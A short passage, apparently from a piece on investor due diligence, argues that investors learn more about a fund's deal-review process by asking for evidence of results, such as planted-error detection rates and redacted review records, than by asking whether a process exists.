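A manager could answer nearly all of these questions well and still have bought the manufacturer, because they cover whether a process exists, and the fund had one. An investor would learn more by asking for results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers found last year, and by picking one old deal and asking for its redacted review record. The investor could then look for a conditional approval and ask who checked that the condition was met before the committee voted.
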